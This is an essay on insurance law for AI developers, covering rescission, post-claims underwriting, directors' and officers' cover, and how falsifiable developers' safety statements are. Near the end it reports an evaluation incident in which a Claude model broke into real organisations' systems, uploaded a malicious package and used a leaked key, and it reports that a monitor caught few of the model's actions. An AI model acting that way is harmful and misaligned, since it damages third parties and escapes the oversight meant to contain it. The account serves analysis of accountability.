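### When insurers look for errors only after a claim

An insurer that plans to check applications only after a claim may put too little effort into reading them when they arrive. Lawyers call this post-claims underwriting. The insurer sells the policy and collects the premiums, but assesses the applicant's risk only when a claim is made. In 1994 a Mississippi court called this "patently unfair", because the policyholder learns of the problem too late to buy other cover.

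Bisco, McCullough and Nyce (2019), in *Postclaim Underwriting and the Verification of Insured Information*, looked for signs of the practice among American life insurers. No insurer reports it directly, so they searched for companies that spent less on assessing applicants and more on investigating claims, while denying or disputing more claims. They found evidence that some insurers followed this pattern and others didn't. The evidence is indirect, since an insurer might also investigate more claims because it suspected more fraud. Life policies usually limit the danger with a clause that stops the insurer from contesting the policy after two years.

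Health insurance is much better documented. Before the reforms of 2010, Americans who bought their own health insurance usually had to answer questions about their medical history. Congressional staff examined what happened when these people became ill, obtaining about 116,000 pages of documents from state regulators and three large insurers: WellPoint, Assurant and UnitedHealth. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Supplemental Information Regarding the Individual Health Insurance Market* (2009) reports that the three companies rescinded at least 19,776 policies from 2003 to 2007. This saved them about $300 million, or roughly $15,000 per policy, not counting future treatment they avoided paying for. The true totals were higher because two companies supplied incomplete data.

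The insurers chose which policyholders to investigate partly based on their illnesses. WellPoint had a list of more than 1,400 diagnoses that automatically triggered a review of the patient's history, and Assurant had more than 2,000. Both lists included breast cancer. UnitedHealth's subsidiary used a computer system that took the cost of treatment into account.

Some of the errors insurers found were innocent or irrelevant. A WellPoint subsidiary rescinded a Virginia man's policy because his form gave his weight as 215 pounds when it was 310. His insurance agent had apparently typed the wrong number and never sent him the form to check. One of the company's senior lawyers objected, but the company went ahead. WellPoint also rescinded the policy of a Texas woman with a lump in her breast because she had not disclosed her osteoporosis.

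WellPoint's head of consumer business told Congress that "rescission is about stopping fraud and material misrepresentations", and denied that the company systematically rewarded employees for rescinding policies. However, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had obtained a performance review in which a WellPoint director received the top score for results that included $9.8 million saved through rescissions. The committee selected its examples to illustrate abuse, so they don't show how many of the 19,776 policyholders had lied. But in settlements with California regulators in 2008 and 2009, WellPoint's subsidiary reversed about 4,070 rescissions and paid $25 million.

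AI developers can protect themselves better than these patients can, because they have lawyers and brokers to check a form before anyone signs it, and they can negotiate its wording. But their insurers would have the same financial reason to look for mistakes after a large claim.

This kind of search also weakens the incentive to tell the truth, because an honest firm may lose its cover over a minor mistake. Suppose that in the 10 per cent cyber case, a liar who makes a claim has a 50 per cent chance of losing its cover and an honest firm has a 30 per cent chance. Lying then adds only 20 percentage points to the risk. The extra expected loss is 10 per cent × 20 per cent × $10 million, or $200,000. The lie saves the same amount, so the threat of losing cover no longer deters it.

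Congress responded by restricting rescission in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which lets health insurers rescind a policy only for fraud or an intentional misrepresentation of a material fact. In April 2010, senior House Democrats wrote to the heads of WellPoint, UnitedHealth, Assurant and other insurers, asking them to stop the practice before the new rule took effect (House Education and Labor Committee's *House Committee Chairs Ask Insurers to Ban Rescissions Ahead of Health Reform* (2010)).

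A limit on rescission is of little use if insurers can treat it as optional. An earlier federal law required health insurers to keep individual policies in force unless the policyholder had committed fraud or intentionally misrepresented a material fact. But the three companies told the committee that they didn't believe they had to prove intent unless state law required it, and most states did not.

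The Affordable Care Act's limit does not apply to an AI developer's liability insurance, but a developer could negotiate a similar term. In the cyber example, such a term might reduce an honest firm's chance of losing its cover from 30 per cent to almost nothing. It would also help some liars keep their cover, because the insurer would have to prove what they knew. Open Casebook's *Information Transfer* makes this argument for strict insurance warranties, which protect an insurer against lies it can't prove were deliberate.

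If the liar's chance of losing its cover fell from 50 to 35 per cent, the expected loss from lying would be $350,000, and the deterrent would be stronger than before. If the chance fell to 15 per cent, the expected loss would be only $150,000 and lying would be profitable. The better rule for an AI developer's policy therefore depends partly on whether the insurer could obtain internal messages showing what the person who signed the application knew.

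## Do AI developers have insurance that could be voided?

The largest AI developers hold ordinary business insurance, and OpenAI reportedly also has some cover for newer AI risks. An insurer could void any of these policies if it proved a material falsehood. But the reported cover is small compared with the losses AI might cause and the cash the developers hold, and insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from their policies. Insurance for directors and officers may give a publicly listed developer a stronger reason to be truthful, because shareholders sue far more often than catastrophes happen.

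### What cover the developers hold

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also said that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Insurers' capacity, the amount of risk they can take on, depends on how much capital they have.

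Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning alone doesn't show that Anthropic is badly insured. Its recent copyright settlement is better evidence. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The prospectus also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit, whereas Anthropic's own insurance will normally have a limit.

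The most widely reported policy limit for a developer is OpenAI's. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. Semafor noted that this figure was disputed, and the figure is now more than a year old. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic plan to use investor funds to settle multibillion dollar lawsuits* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also had traditional business insurance.

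Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, told the Financial Times that "we don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models. He was most concerned about a mistake that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". An insurer can usually absorb a large loss at one client, but if thousands of its clients use the same model, one failure could cause losses for all of them at once.

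OpenAI has considered self-insuring by setting aside some of its investors' money to pay for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Google and Microsoft self-insure more formally through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent companies (Trout 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*).

The threat of rescission has little force under either arrangement. If the developer has no policy, there is nothing to rescind, and if a captive refused to pay its parent, the money would stay within the same corporate group. If the captive had passed some of the risk to an outside reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), the reinsurer would have a financial interest in whether the developer had told the truth.

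### How much a developer would lose

The table compares a $300 million policy with four losses. The NotPetya figure is the cost to all victims of that 2017 cyberattack, and the last figure comes from a hypothetical scenario in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). A court might hold a developer responsible for only part of losses like these.

| Loss | Size | Share that $300 million would pay |
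|---|---|---|
| Property damage at which California's definition of catastrophic risk begins | $1 billion | 30% |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| NotPetya cyberattack, worldwide | About $10 billion | 3% |
| Direct damage in an AI catastrophe scenario | About $100 billion | 0.3% |

A developer that lost such a policy would miss the money, but the largest developers could survive without it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. A payment of $300 million would be about 0.2 per cent of that cash. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, though, so not all of the cash is spare.

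A developer's wealth doesn't change whether lying is profitable on average. In the earlier catastrophe example, the policy had to be worth more than $1.1 billion to deter a lie, and a $300 million policy is well short of that. But a smaller firm might tell the truth anyway, because it could not survive a large uninsured loss. A developer with $131 billion could cover the $300 million itself, so it doesn't have that reason to be truthful.

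A rich developer can also go without the insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that many large firms buy insurance partly for the services that come with it, such as help preventing losses and handling claims. If an insurer asked too many questions about model weights, such a firm could hire consultants and pay its own claims. A smaller developer may not have that choice, especially if its customers or lenders require it to be insured. The threat of losing cover will therefore probably work best against the companies with the least powerful models.

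The threat of voiding a policy should also work better for routine claims than for catastrophes. If a developer faces lawsuits every year over bad advice or injured users, it may expect to use its insurance often, and each claim gives the insurer another reason to reread the application. This assumes the policy covers AI claims.

### Policies that don't mention AI, and policies that exclude it

Many existing policies cover AI losses without mentioning them, which insurers call silent cover. For example, a general liability policy might promise to pay if the insured company injures someone, and a court could apply that promise to an injury caused by a chatbot. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect silent cover to make worries about uninsured AI liability look exaggerated. They also predict that policies written specifically for AI will grow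 as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance started small and became a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

Trout and colleagues worry more about silent cover, because insurers haven't charged for the risk. They cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents, AI systems that act with little supervision. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

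A silent policy is hard to void over a false statement about AI safety. If the insurer asked nothing about AI, the developer probably gave no false answer. In California, the insurer could argue that the developer concealed a fact it should have volunteered, but a court might find that the insurer gave up its right to the information by not asking. The insurer would also struggle to prove materiality. If it ignored AI when it set the premium, it can't easily show that it would have charged more had it known the developer's misuse monitoring was off.

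Some insurers now exclude AI losses. They can then refuse to pay for harm caused by AI models without proving that the developer made a false statement. But the developer also has less reason to tell the truth about its monitoring, because it has no cover for that harm to lose. The insurer could still threaten to void the rest of the policy, such as cover for a fire at the office, if a false answer was material to the policy as a whole.

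A narrower exclusion could give developers a reason to improve their controls. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that insurers' retreat from AI cover may raise safety standards. It says this happened in the 2010s, when insurers were nervous about cyberattacks and multi-factor authentication (MFA) became common. That may be true where a firm can regain its cover by installing a particular control. But Hamilton did not finish installing MFA in time, even though its policy excluded losses caused by the lack of it. A blanket exclusion for AI gives developers even less reason to improve their controls, because no control will restore their cover.

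### Policies written for AI

Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are competing to fill the gap. They help insurers price AI risks and provide cover that names those risks. Their main customers appear to be companies that sell or use AI products, whose business clients want reassurance before they buy. Trout and colleagues think such companies could obtain cover worth billions of dollars by 2030, provided insurers cooperate on matters such as incident data and standards. The report's contributors include staff of AIUC and several insurers, who would benefit if this market grew. Even they doubt ordinary insurance can cover societal-scale catastrophes, and they propose special institutions for those.

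AI insurers have no standard set of questions for applicants. Trout and colleagues describe the new AI policies as early and inconsistent, and recommend that trade bodies draft standard application forms and definitions. For now, the effect of a false answer depends on each policy's wording and on the ordinary law of misrepresentation. An AI insurer could make the application the basis of the policy, as Columbia Casualty did with Cottage Health, or, as a large developer would probably insist, agree to rescind only for deliberate lies.

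An audit against a standard can give an insurer better evidence than an applicant's own answers. Under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, outside assessors test the agent and examine its safeguards. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers consider which standards an applicant has been audited against and use the audit report to speed up their own assessment. They compare this with Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity.

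Certification also changes what the insurer might have to prove after a loss. The insurer could compare the company's systems with a written requirement and with what the company showed the assessor, instead of arguing about what a "yes" to a vague question meant. But a certificate describes the safeguards only at the time of the test, so the insurer would also need a warranty that the company will keep them running.

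A standard for agents suits a business selling a customer-service agent better than a developer guarding model weights. An assessor might find that an agent refuses fraudulent refunds without learning whether two people must approve each export of the weights it runs on. AIUC also has a commercial interest in companies seeking certificates, so a strict insurer would want to know how often applicants fail.

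### Insurance for directors and officers

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for lawsuits against a company's directors and executives over how they did their jobs. At a publicly traded company, it usually also covers the company against claims that it misled investors. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising D&O costs in its prospectus.

A developer may have misled its D&O insurer about a safety control even if the insurer never asked about one. Many D&O policies define the application to include the company's recent filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so a false statement in a prospectus can count as a false statement to the insurer. The definitions vary, and a system card or safety framework that appears only on the company's website may fall outside them.

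Suppose a developer states in its prospectus that it monitors all its models for misuse, although it switched off monitoring for one model months ago. A criminal uses that model in a cyberattack, the truth comes out, the share price falls and shareholders sue. The D&O insurer could argue that the prospectus was part of the application and try to void the policy when the directors need it to pay their lawyers. The insurer would have a good argument that the statement was material, because it had insured the risk that the company would mislead investors.

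Shareholders in the United States often sue after a company's share price falls sharply, so in any given year a claim is much more likely than an AI catastrophe. The people who approve the company's public statements also have their own money at stake. Executives are likely to care about who will pay for a defence lawyer next year, even if they may care little about a policy covering losses ten years from now.

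Clauses protecting innocent directors weaken this threat. Without such a clause, one person's lie can void everyone's cover, as it did for the innocent partner in *Tuzzolino*, the Illinois law firm case. D&O policies therefore commonly contain a severability clause, which treats each director as a separate applicant. Only the directors and executives who knew about the false statement then lose their cover, though the company may lose its own if its chief executive or finance chief knew. Some insurers also agree never to rescind the part of the policy that protects individual directors when the company can't pay for their defence.

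These clauses are fair to outside directors, who can't inspect a developer's servers. But they also protect a director who never asked whether the prospectus was accurate. If only an engineer knew that the monitoring was off, the insurer may be unable to void anyone's cover. By contrast, the German court that ruled against the timber wholesaler treated a careless guess as deceit.

A developer can negotiate the clauses before it sells shares. In *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits* (Snape, 2026), an executive at the insurance broker Relation said that brokers should help companies assess their cover well before an offering reaches the market. The developer can also word its statements carefully. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that its safeguards might fail or that people might get around them, and says that the company may delay a model if it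 needs more testing. An insurer would struggle to prove either statement false.

### Would insurers check what developers tell them?

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked, and offer lower premiums to firms that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this mostly didn't happen, and that insurers will have even less influence over the safety of AI.

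Trout asks under what conditions insurance reduces harm. Insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Insurers can offset this by charging careful clients less, monitoring clients, requiring them to follow a safety standard, or refusing claims from those who broke the terms of their policies. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

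Insurance is more likely to improve safety in an industry that would take too little care without it. In Trout's view, frontier AI is such an industry because developers are racing for customers, rivals benefit from any safety research a developer pays for, and young companies tend to underestimate rare disasters. A developer might also cause more damage than it could pay for. This is less of a concern for a company with Anthropic's cash, although $131 billion would not cover the worst scenarios. Whether insurers would improve safety depends on the kind of risk, policyholder, insurer and market, and the two sides disagree about several of these.

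Insurers have little data on how often AI causes harm, and that data soon goes out of date. Schwarcz and Wolff note that cyber insurers were unprepared for a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many firms' premiums. Trout replies that every new risk begins without a history, and that insurers can learn about AI through red-teaming, which means attacking a live model to see how it fails. He adds that nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000.

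The reply is persuasive about pricing but less so about honesty. Red-teaming could show an insurer that a model helps with cyberattacks despite the developer's claim that it refuses, but it could not show who has access to the weights.

**Competition and expertise.** Most insurers lack staff who can assess an AI developer's systems. An insurer that hired them would have to charge more and ask for more access, and brokers could take their clients to a less demanding rival. Schwarcz and Wolff say this pressure is why many cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires even though they know of more accurate methods. Trout answers that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously, get information from cloud companies, and agree on certain controls to require, including multi-factor authentication.

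*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the pessimists some support. It says that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let underwriters reduce risk as well as price it. Scanning has probably made some false answers riskier, but mainly those about systems visible from outside.

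There are also very few frontier developers, and each would be a valuable client, so an insurer would have less power to demand a close inspection than it would with a small manufacturer. Trout implicitly accepts that competition between insurers is a problem, since his preferred solution is a single specialised insurer covering the major developers.

Because cyber insurers can't measure security well, most base their premiums on a firm's revenue and industry. A firm that improves its security therefore saves little. Trout argues that even crude premiums can restrain AI developers, because a company that deploys more AI will pay more. Such premiums could discourage reckless growth if they were large enough, but they don't reward a developer for having a safety control or telling the truth about it.

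Crude pricing also makes a policy harder to void. If an insurer would have charged the same premium whether or not a developer monitored for misuse, a false claim about monitoring may not be material. The claim would be material if the insurer refused to cover anyone without monitoring. Trout wants insurers to require a strong safety and security standard before they issue a policy, and an insurer that applied such a rule consistently could easily show that it would have turned the developer away. But a strict minimum gives applicants more reason to lie, as with cyber insurers' questions about MFA.

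An insurer can cut its losses by making a client safer or by making the client harder to sue. After a cyberattack, the lawyers that insurers provide sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because the victims might use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that insurers then can't learn from past claims. Without the record, an insurer could also miss a false answer in the client's application.

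Trout agrees that this happens and thinks only new laws on disclosure and liability can fix it. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Such a report would help an insurer compare the controls that existed with those the developer had described. But a developer facing a billion-dollar lawsuit would have good reason to resist writing one.

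Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one fault could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's clients. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to exclude such losses or limit how much cover they sell, as cyber insurers have done. Trout expects the same if governments do nothing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many restricted cover for terrorism or stopped selling it.

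But he argues that catastrophes are also where insurers could do the most good. An insurer with billions of dollars at risk from one accident can't rely on spreading the loss among many clients, so it has to study the danger and inspect the companies that might cause it. American nuclear insurers do this with the plants they cover. On this argument, an insurer with $300 million at stake would do some checking, but much less than one with $10 billion at stake.

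Trout proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If the developers insured one another, each would pay part of the cost of a rival's accident and would want someone to check the rival's answers. They could also punish a false answer before any accident, for example by raising the offender's premium. A developer might hesitate to let an insurer partly owned by its competitors inspect its security systems, so the mutual would need inspectors who didn't share what they learned with the other members.

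The mutual's independence matters too, because members that all had weak controls might prefer not to examine one another's closely. Trout thinks a mutual would be independent enough because no single policyholder would control its board. He does not expect developers to create one that covers catastrophes unless the government encourages or compels them. He therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement that developers insure against catastrophic risks without using captives.

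## Which AI safety statements are definite enough to be proved false?

The easiest statements to disprove are those about what a developer's systems do now or which tests it has already run. An insurer can show that a developer broke a promise if the promise contained a date or a number. It can rarely disprove a judgment such as "the risk is low", and speakers usually aren't legally liable for judgments they honestly hold. AI developers mix descriptions of current systems, reports of past tests, promises and judgments in the same documents.

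The table sorts eight examples. Most come from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European rules. One comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents, and another from the company's August risk report, described in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment, egress is outgoing network traffic, and a misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions.

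| Kind | Statement | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Model weights have "encryption (at rest and in transit)" (OpenAI) | An unencrypted copy of the weights |
| Present fact | Model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (OpenAI) | A default setting that lets models connect freely to the internet |
| Completed procedure | A new frontier model has a capability assessment "prior to the first external deployment" (Google) | A release date earlier than the assessment, unless an exception applied |
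| Completed procedure | A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious as the four (Anthropic) | Logs of a smaller search, or of a serious case that the search did find |
| Promise | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" (Anthropic) | More than six months without a report |
| Promise | "We will maintain equally or more robust measures over time" (Anthropic) | A weaker safeguard, if both sides can agree how to measure robustness |
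| Judgment | The risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations is "low" (Axios) | Evidence that Anthropic did not believe it |
| Judgment | "We implement state-of-the-art security mitigations" (Google) | Probably nothing |

### Facts and completed procedures

Statements about present facts and completed procedures are the most useful to an insurer, because even New York's narrow definition of a representation covers them. The usual difficulty is that their scope is unclear. OpenAI's phrase "by default", for example, allows an unstated number of exceptions, so one unrestricted server would not make the statement false.

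A statement can also be true of a company's main product and false elsewhere. Anthropic runs classifiers, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. "We use classifiers to block bioweapon requests" would have been accurate for the public but not for the contractors. ICS similarly answered "yes" when asked about multi-factor authentication, which protected only its firewall.

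Claims about completed procedures are fairly easy to check because the procedures have dates. But Google says in a footnote that it may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It reassesses later versions only if it decides they have changed enough to matter. A buyer who is told "we tested it before release" may therefore be using a version that Google has never fully assessed.

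The statement also leaves out how good the test was. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found in Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. The company could still truthfully have told an insurer that it had audited the model.

### Promises

In New York, an insurer should write a promise about the future into the policy as a warranty. California treats a representation about the future as a promise unless it only stated a belief or expectation. A promise can also be a lie if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English court held company directors liable for misstating what they intended to do with money they were borrowing, because a person's intention is a fact. Proving what a company intended is difficult without its internal messages.

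A broken promise is easy to identify when the promise includes a number. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its policy's change log that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the delay had improved the tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. That reason is sensible, but the extension also shows that a developer can respond to a missed commitment by loosening it.

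### Judgments and vague praise

The leading American case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Investors sued a pharmacy services company that had told them it believed its contracts were legal. The US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the speaker may be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it misled investors by leaving out facts, such as that it had never consulted a lawyer.

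*Omnicare* concerned what companies tell investors, so a court hearing an insurance dispute does not have to follow it. The UK's Insurance Act makes a similar distinction, however. It requires material statements of fact to be substantially correct, but material statements of expectation or belief only have to be made in good faith.

Anthropic's risk ratings show how much this protects a developer. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low but not negligible". Axios reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. One incident had happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. The February rating therefore rested on incomplete facts, but it was not false if Anthropic believed it and had a fair basis for it. An outside reviewer's disagreement would not prove a rating false either. METR's *Review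 of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that another "very low" rating in February lacked adequate support, which is different from finding that Anthropic doubted it.

Some judgments admit a possible danger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical hacking abilities. To prove that statement false, someone would have to show that OpenAI could have ruled them out. An insurer would have little reason to try, since the statement warned it of the danger.

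Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, gives an insurer or customer even less basis for a claim. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller's mere opinion or praise does not create a warranty. Courts reason that a sensible buyer does not rely on such statements. "State-of-the-art security" is probably puffery, although it might be definite enough to test in a contract that named a standard. Google comes closer to a testable claim when it recommends "Security Level 2+" for models with certain dangerous capabilities. That level builds on a published scale from the research organisation RAND, but Google says only that the extra measures "may include" items such as background checks.

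### What revisions do to a promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version had committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

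Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but a customer who chose Anthropic in January because of the old commitment could not have enforced it in March unless it was in the contract. The old commitment was also weaker than it sounds, because under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

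A revision can also change what a statement of present fact means. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard behind the protections it introduced that month. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. After that date, "We meet our ASL-3 standard" would have meant less protection against a rogue employee than before.

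Other clauses let a developer depart from its own description without revising the framework. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards described in its risk reports "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". To prove a breach, an insurer would have to show that Anthropic departed from the description in a noteworthy way and failed to report it. Google warns that it "may change" its approach "over time". OpenAI (2026) also expects its approach to keep evolving, and commits to publishing the reasons for material changes within 30 days.

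Developers need some freedom to revise their safety frameworks because their models and the known threats change quickly. But Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between late February and early July 2026, so a one-year insurance policy could easily span several. An insurer that wants a stable promise should attach a dated version of the framework to the insurance policy and require its consent to any change.

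### How specific are the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It grouped them under four equally weighted headings: how a developer identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the process.

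Each framework's score on a criterion ranged from 0 per cent, if it didn't mention the criterion, to 100 per cent, if it met the criterion to the highest standard. A partial answer with little detail scored 25 per cent. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so developers could improve a great deal by copying one another. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The study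 concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

A framework loses marks for leaving out a subject as well as for describing it vaguely, so these percentages do not measure specificity alone. The benchmark is also deliberately ambitious. The scores are based on what companies wrote, not what they did. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

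The scores predate the current versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google documents, which contain more that an outsider could check. Anthropic now has deadlines for its risk reports and promises to show the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees. OpenAI's new framework lists specific security controls and requires a review of the framework every 12 months. Google has added detail on its process, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

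The new commitments mostly concern publication and procedure. Google still decides for itself whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". An insurer could now more easily prove that a report was late, but not that a model was too dangerous to release.

### A test environment that was not isolated

In 2026, Anthropic ran hacking exercises in which a Claude model had to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. But the environments, which Anthropic's partner Irregular had built, were connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew this until July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs.

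Anthropic eventually identified four incidents, involving seven runs, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In the one Anthropic found most concerning for misalignment, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

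Suppose a developer in the same position had signed an insurance application on 1 May stating, "Our hacking tests run in environments with no internet access," and sincerely believed it.

The developer's statement that there was "no internet access" was almost certainly false if the connection was open on the day it signed. The developer could argue that the statement was true in substance because most tests caused no trouble, but the wording allows no exceptions. The insurer would need network records from around 1 May, since proof of a fault in January would not show that it still existed in May. Less absolute wording could protect a developer. Anthropic wrote in July that "most" of its hacking evaluations are not connected to the internet, which a few open environments would not disprove.

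The statement about isolation was probably material. The usual safeguards against hacking would have interfered with the tests, so the models ran without them and outsiders depended heavily on the isolation. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The developer's best reply is that testers sometimes allow internet access on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute did so when it tested Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If the insurer covered other developers that ran tests with deliberate internet access, it would find materiality harder to prove. But testers can supervise a connection they know about, and the Institute's test led to an incident too.

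The developer's good faith would not save the policy under the ordinary rule in the three states with AI safety acts, although a "knowledge and belief" form would help in Illinois. In California, the developer might also keep the policy if it had made clear that it was repeating what its partner had said, unless the partner counted as its agent.

The state AI acts would excuse the developer only if its belief was both sincere and reasonable. Anthropic lists checks that could have revealed the problem sooner, including testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began. A regulator could use such a list to argue that a developer that ran none of them lacked reasonable grounds for its belief.

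An insurer that had relied on the flat statement would therefore have a good case for rescission, even though nobody had lied. In New York, it would have to stop accepting premiums once it learned of the fault. Integris failed to do this.

The insurer would also depend on the developer's candour for its evidence. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and it later searched 481 million transcripts for other incidents. If a developer could lose its whole policy by publishing the results of such a search, other developers might decide not to search.

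Anthropic's explanation of the models' behaviour was much harder to test than the network connection. In July it stated as fact that Claude "believed" the real systems were part of the exercise, although this was a judgment. For the September assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence it saw. The model continued its attack when the evidence of a real environment became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its reasoning had been biased, and that the company should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed".

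Hinton (2026) argues in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* that a developer could truthfully answer "yes" to every question an insurer asks about its controls, even if they were switched off when they mattered. A control that is running may also fail. When Anthropic tested a monitoring system on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, and about 50 per cent when researchers hid that reasoning. A developer using either setup could truthfully say, "We monitor our models."

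### Making a vague statement testable

OpenAI's statement that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" could become a warranty like this one:

> From 1 January to 31 December 2027, whenever the developer or a contractor tests a model without its standard safeguards against hacking, the test environment will block all outgoing connections except to addresses on the attached list. Before each test, the developer will try to reach ten addresses not on the list and keep the results for three years. It will not start the test if any attempt succeeds. The head of security may waive these rules in writing beforehand, for no more than five tests.

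The wording specifies the period, the tests it covers, the result that counts as a failure and the number of exceptions. An auditor could compare the developer's list of tests with its stored results, and a missing result would prove a breach. Nobody would need to reconstruct how the network was set up months earlier. In Anthropic's case, a check like this would probably have exposed the open connection before any model used it.

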